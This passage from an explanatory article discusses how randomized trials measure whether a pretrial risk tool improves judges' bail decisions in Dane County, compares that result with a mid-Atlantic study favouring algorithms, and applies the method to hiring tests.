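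The required ratio depends on the outcome. In the preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues report a ratio of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent offences. Only 5% of defendants committed a violent offence, so a tool that recommends bail for over a third of them makes many needless recommendations for each violent offence it could catch.

The same approach can assess any rule that researchers can apply to the case records, including one no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same facts about each defendant that the tool uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the tool, Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more needless bails than the judges did. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers tested only one prompt on a model that is now old, and the model did not have the police account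 or the lawyers' arguments.

They also looked for cases in which showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants who had a flag for violence and fairly high scores for both missing court and new offences. This rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### What the method assumes

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the subtraction also requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the bail decision. Dane County judges could also order monitoring, drug testing or no contact with a particular person. If the recommendation changed which of these they ordered, and that changed how defendants behaved, the method would count the effect as a change in the judges' accuracy.

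A judge's decision in one case must also not depend on whether the judge saw the tool's printout in earlier cases. The same judges handled cases with and without printouts, so a judge who learned something from the printouts might have applied it in cases without them, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. The researchers reduced the risk of this carry-over by using only each defendant's first case, and Imai and colleagues found no evidence of it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can shift the effect that a trial like this estimates.

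Court records are an imperfect reference standard too. Police don't learn of every offence, and how many they record depends partly on local resources. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust missed court dates more, because a court can record them directly. The tool produced more needless bails than the judges on that measure too.

A deeper problem is that the method treats cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, whether or not bail would have prevented the offence. In the earlier data, 22% of defendants who received cash bail from unaided judges committed a new offence anyway, since many people pay and go free. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, most of the bail decisions that the method scores as correct prevented nothing, and changing bail decisions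 could have done little to reduce crime, even with perfect predictions. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what happens after release on a signature bond, because comparing both outcomes for the same person would need stronger assumptions.

The results also come from one county, in a state with no bail-bond industry to lend defendants bail money. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second trial of the same tool in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the police account and any criminal history they chose to look up. In randomly chosen cases, they also saw the tool's scores. Because these judges had less information of their own, they might benefit more from the tool, or they might follow its mistakes more readily.

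### Why another study favours the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, which seems to contradict the Dane County result. Much of the conflict may come from the studies' different benchmarks. In Dane County, the researchers compared judges who set bail in 25% of cases with a fixed recommendation that would have set it in about 36%. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

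An invented example shows how the same tool could lose one comparison and win the other. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 would offend if released.

| Who decides | Cash bails | Needless bails | Misses | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 250 | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Tool at its fixed cut-off | 360 | 215 | 155 | 370 |
| Tool at the judges' bail rate | 250 | 135 | 185 | 320 |

This tool ranks defendants better than the judges do, but its cut-off is too strict. A court would make more errors if it adopted the tool's recommendations, but fewer if it used the ranking and kept its own bail rate. Nobody has shown that this happened in Dane County, where the tool seems to have ranked defendants poorly as well. Researchers could check by applying Ben-Michael and colleagues' method to the tool at a less strict cut-off.

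The two studies also answer different questions:

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Judges with and without the tool | Judges with the tool, and the tool alone |
| How it handles hidden outcomes | Random access to the tool | A rota of judges who differ in leniency |
| What it supports | Showing this tool to these judges had no clear effect on accuracy | Most judges chose whom to release less well than the tool would have |
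| What it can't show | Whether judges beat the tool at the same bail rate | Whether judges would do better without the tool |

Both findings could therefore be true, since judges can overrule a good tool in the wrong cases. The setting may also matter, because the mid-Atlantic judges had little information besides a written report, while the Dane County judges could learn more from lawyers on both sides. The two places also used different tools, and a tool that works well in one place may work poorly in another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of six pretrial tools. Given a random defendant who went on to fail and a random one who didn't, the tools gave the higher score to the one who failed 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

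Other estimates also depend on researchers' assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that an algorithm could improve decisions where such mistakes occurred. But whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

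### Applying the method to hiring

An employer could run the same experiment by randomly choosing when managers see a hiring test's score. Here a miss is a bad hire, and the equivalent of a needless bail is rejecting someone who would have done well. Suppose managers hire 100 of 1,000 applicants in each group. Without the score, 60 of the hires do well, and with it 66 do, so bad hires fall from 40 to 34. Because the share of applicants who would do well is the same in both groups, six more good hires also mean six fewer wrong rejections. The score therefore prevents 12 errors per 1,000 applicants, although the employer still doesn't know how many good applicants it rejected in total.

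The assumptions are harder to meet in hiring than in a courtroom. Applicants compete for the same jobs, so showing a manager one person's score affects everyone else's chances. The employer would have to randomise whole vacancies instead of individual applicants, and would need many vacancies. A supervisor who knows a new employee scored well may also offer better training or more patience. To prevent this, the employer would have to keep the score from anyone who manages or evaluates the person after hiring.

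The employer would learn much less from the experiment about letting the test choose by itself. Suppose the test would also pick 100 people, only 40 of whom the managers chose. The employer has no record of how the other 60 would have done, so the difference between the test's errors and the managers' could fall anywhere in a range 120 cases wide per 1,000 applicants. That is three times the number of bad hires that managers made without the score. To narrow the range, the employer would have to hire some of the people the test would pick and the managers would reject.
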